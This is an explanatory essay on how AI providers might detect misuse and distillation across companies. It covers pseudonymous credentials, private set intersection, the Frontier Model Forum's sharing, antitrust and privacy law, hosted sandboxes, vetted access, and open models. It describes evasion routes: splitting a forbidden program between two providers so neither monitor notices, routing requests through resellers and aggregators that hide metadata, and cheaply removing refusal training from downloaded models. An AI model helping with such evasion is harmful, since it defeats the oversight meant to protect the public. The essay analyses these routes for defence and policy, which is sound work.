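Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as a possible defence. In one common design, an authority checks a person's passport once and certifies a secret number that stays on the person's device. When the person opens an account, the device combines this secret with the provider's public number to produce a pseudonym. The device can then prove that the pseudonym came from a certified secret without revealing the secret.

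Suppose the secret is 6, and the public numbers of two providers are 2 and 3. The device raises the provider's number to the power of the secret, divides by 23 and uses the remainder as the person's pseudonym. For the first provider, 2⁶ is 64, which leaves 18. For the second, 3⁶ is 729, which leaves 16. If the same person tries to open another account with the first provider, the result is 18 again, so the provider recognises a returning customer without learning a name. With realistically large numbers, nobody could work out the secret or tell that the two pseudonyms belong to one person.

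The published checks at Anthropic and OpenAI ask for the document itself rather than a pseudonym. Pseudonyms would let a provider enforce a limit per person and keep a banned customer from coming back. But because the pseudonyms differ between providers, two companies couldn't use them to find out that they share a customer.

### When a task crosses two companies

Identifying the customers that providers share matters when a composite system uses several companies' models. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask AI companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators such as OpenRouter.

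Suppose a forbidden program needs three functions. Two people each get the first two functions from provider A and the third from provider B. Thousands of innocent customers ask for the same functions, so neither provider has a reason to look at these two people. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Provider A's log | Provider B's log | Customers in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who asked for these functions | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25 |
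| Customers building the forbidden program | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share building it | 0.01% | 0.01% | 8% |

The companies could narrow the search to 25 customers by comparing payment cards. That would justify asking them what they are working on, but it wouldn't justify a ban, because 23 of them are innocent. The companies would also have compared data on almost 40,000 people to find the other two.

Cryptography can reduce this loss of privacy. In one form of private set intersection, each company turns its customers' card numbers into code numbers and raises them to a secret power. The companies then exchange the results, and each raises the other's to its own secret power. The order in which the powers are applied doesn't matter, so a card that both companies have on file produces the same final value. Each company learns which customers they share and very little about the others. The method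 misses a customer who pays each company with a different card.

A think tank quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* suggests sharing account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. Ordinary hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text, match only if two prompts are identical, so they would reveal a template sent to several companies but not a reworded version.

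### What the companies share now

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, which include profiling threat actors and improving misuse detection. The Forum reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and it plans to include non-member companies.

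It is less clear how much they share about distillation. Didit points out that the Forum's February distillation brief makes no recommendations about account verification or rate limits. In April, Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation attempts.

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described more limited cooperation in testimony that Just Security quotes. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Both accounts can be true if the companies exchange some warning signs but don't plan a joint response.

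### Competition law and privacy law

Competitors can violate US antitrust law by exchanging information, even if they never agree on prices. Reuters' *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026) explains that the risk depends on what the companies share and how they use it. A list of stolen payment cards should therefore be much safer to exchange than a list of large customers and what they buy. But evidence about distillation can contain both, since a harvester is often a large customer.

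An article in Just Security argues that legal uncertainty is a central reason companies don't work together more. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and getting their opinion on a specific plan often takes months. Its authors developed an earlier proposal for a new law, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but Meserole's testimony supports their argument.

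The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would exempt some of this sharing from antitrust law. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed security risk. They would also need internal controls to keep the information from being used for other purposes. The bill wouldn't permit them to exchange price or cost information, divide up the market or organise a boycott.

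The exemption would cover only some of the uses discussed here. It includes distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, if the distillation poses a significant threat to national security. It also includes help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons. It would probably not cover a European start-up that distils a model to save money, or someone who splits an ordinary fraud into separate requests.

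A less drastic option is guidance from the antitrust agencies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed a special exemption, but many welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. But the experts were asked about agreements to slow the release of AI, which are much riskier for competition than sharing evidence of fraud. Just Security's main objection is that guidance wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state law.

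Providers that cooperate risk private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit accusing those four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit concerns a different kind of cooperation, but it probably makes their lawyers more cautious about all kinds.

None of this changes privacy law, and the Senate bill deals only with antitrust. EU data protection law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but a company must weigh that interest against its customers' rights and share no more data than necessary. Anthropic has promised to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires wider disclosure. Giving a competitor a list of verified names would seem to break that promise.

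Sharing can also increase the harm of a false alarm. A data-labelling firm wrongly banned by one provider can switch to another, but if the providers share a list of banned customers, it could lose access to all of them. Sharing the underlying evidence instead would let each provider decide for itself, though they might still make the same mistake.

### Running the software for the customer

A provider that also runs the program using its model's answers can see what happens to them. A hosted agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the provider's servers, where the provider can record the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. If someone uses such an agent to join the three functions that list, compress and upload files, the provider can see the finished program and where it sends the files. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such trusted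 evidence adds information that their proof doesn't cover.

The provider can also restrict the agent's tools, for example by letting it contact only approved addresses. But once the customer downloads the code, the provider can't see what happens to it. A stricter service could keep the code on the server and return only results. That might suit a company that wants a sales forecast, but not one that wants to build its own product.

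Customers give up privacy and independence when they use a provider's hosted system. The provider sees their files and results as well as their prompts, and they may not be able to combine its model with a competitor's. If providers offered their best models only in hosted form, they would gain evidence and a great deal of power over the companies that build on those models.

### Verified access for sensitive work

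If only certain kinds of help are dangerous, a provider can restrict those to people it has vetted, such as security teams that test their own employers' systems, without verifying everyone else. Sun and colleagues found that a monitor can stop forbidden tasks with far fewer wrong refusals when the provider recognises its innocent customers. Vetting is one way to recognise them.

Such programmes became more common in 2026. Anthropic first gave a preview of Mythos to a limited set of trusted partners for defensive work, and OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 in a similar way at the US government's request. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require identity or business checks for certain models and features. Some of these models and features also require OpenAI to review the customer separately or approve individual users.

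Vetting works best for people with a well-known employer. An independent researcher may do equally legitimate work but find it harder to prove. Vetting can also harm competition by giving those who get early access an advantage over those who don't. ProMarket argues that Project Glasswing, a security coalition, may break US antitrust law by collectively excluding outsiders from important data and best practices.

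Restricted access is also less effective against distillation if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone, because, as Just Security notes, access to any one of several similar models could be enough for a distiller. The companies could agree to restrict all of them temporarily, but a court might treat that as an illegal agreement to limit supply.

### Customers who want the provider to see less

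Many honest customers want providers to keep less of their data. A hospital or law firm may choose zero data retention because text that the provider has deleted can't leak from its servers or turn up in a lawsuit years later. But the provider's monitor then has no history to compare requests with. OpenAI's automated monitoring for these customers is a reasonable compromise, but it still requires the provider to keep some information from one interaction to the next.

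Buying a model through a cloud company also has ordinary advantages, such as a single bill and a contract that the customer's lawyers have already approved. But it leaves the sign-up and payment records with the cloud company, whose contract with the model's developer determines what the developer receives.

Resellers can exploit this arrangement. Okta found a reseller whose published example of a Claude answer contained an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud platform. The reseller attributed its low prices to start-up credit, and Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 of it. Okta reported its findings to Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Okta can probably share such reports more easily than model companies can share theirs with each other, because it doesn't compete with any of them.

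Aggregators let customers compare prices and switch models during an outage. They can also keep each provider from profiling the people who use a small business's application. The US agencies complain that some aggregators automatically obscure user metadata, which helps distillers avoid detection. An aggregator could serve both privacy and detection fairly well by giving each customer a permanent code and withholding the customer's name from the provider. The provider could then link each customer's requests, but only if the aggregator was honest.

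None of these measures identifies someone who buys finished conversations. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to stop than direct attacks.

### Models on private machines

Nothing in this section applies to a model that people can download and run themselves, because there is no account to verify, log to share or hosted sandbox to watch. Just Security adds that users can cheaply undo the training that makes a downloaded model refuse certain requests. Someone who can't get one piece of a task from a provider may therefore be able to produce it with an open model, if the model is good enough.

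The availability of open models also limits how strict a provider can usefully be, because each additional check gives customers a reason to switch to one, including honest customers who dislike showing a passport. The strongest closed models can still do things that open ones can't, but that advantage doesn't last long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026.
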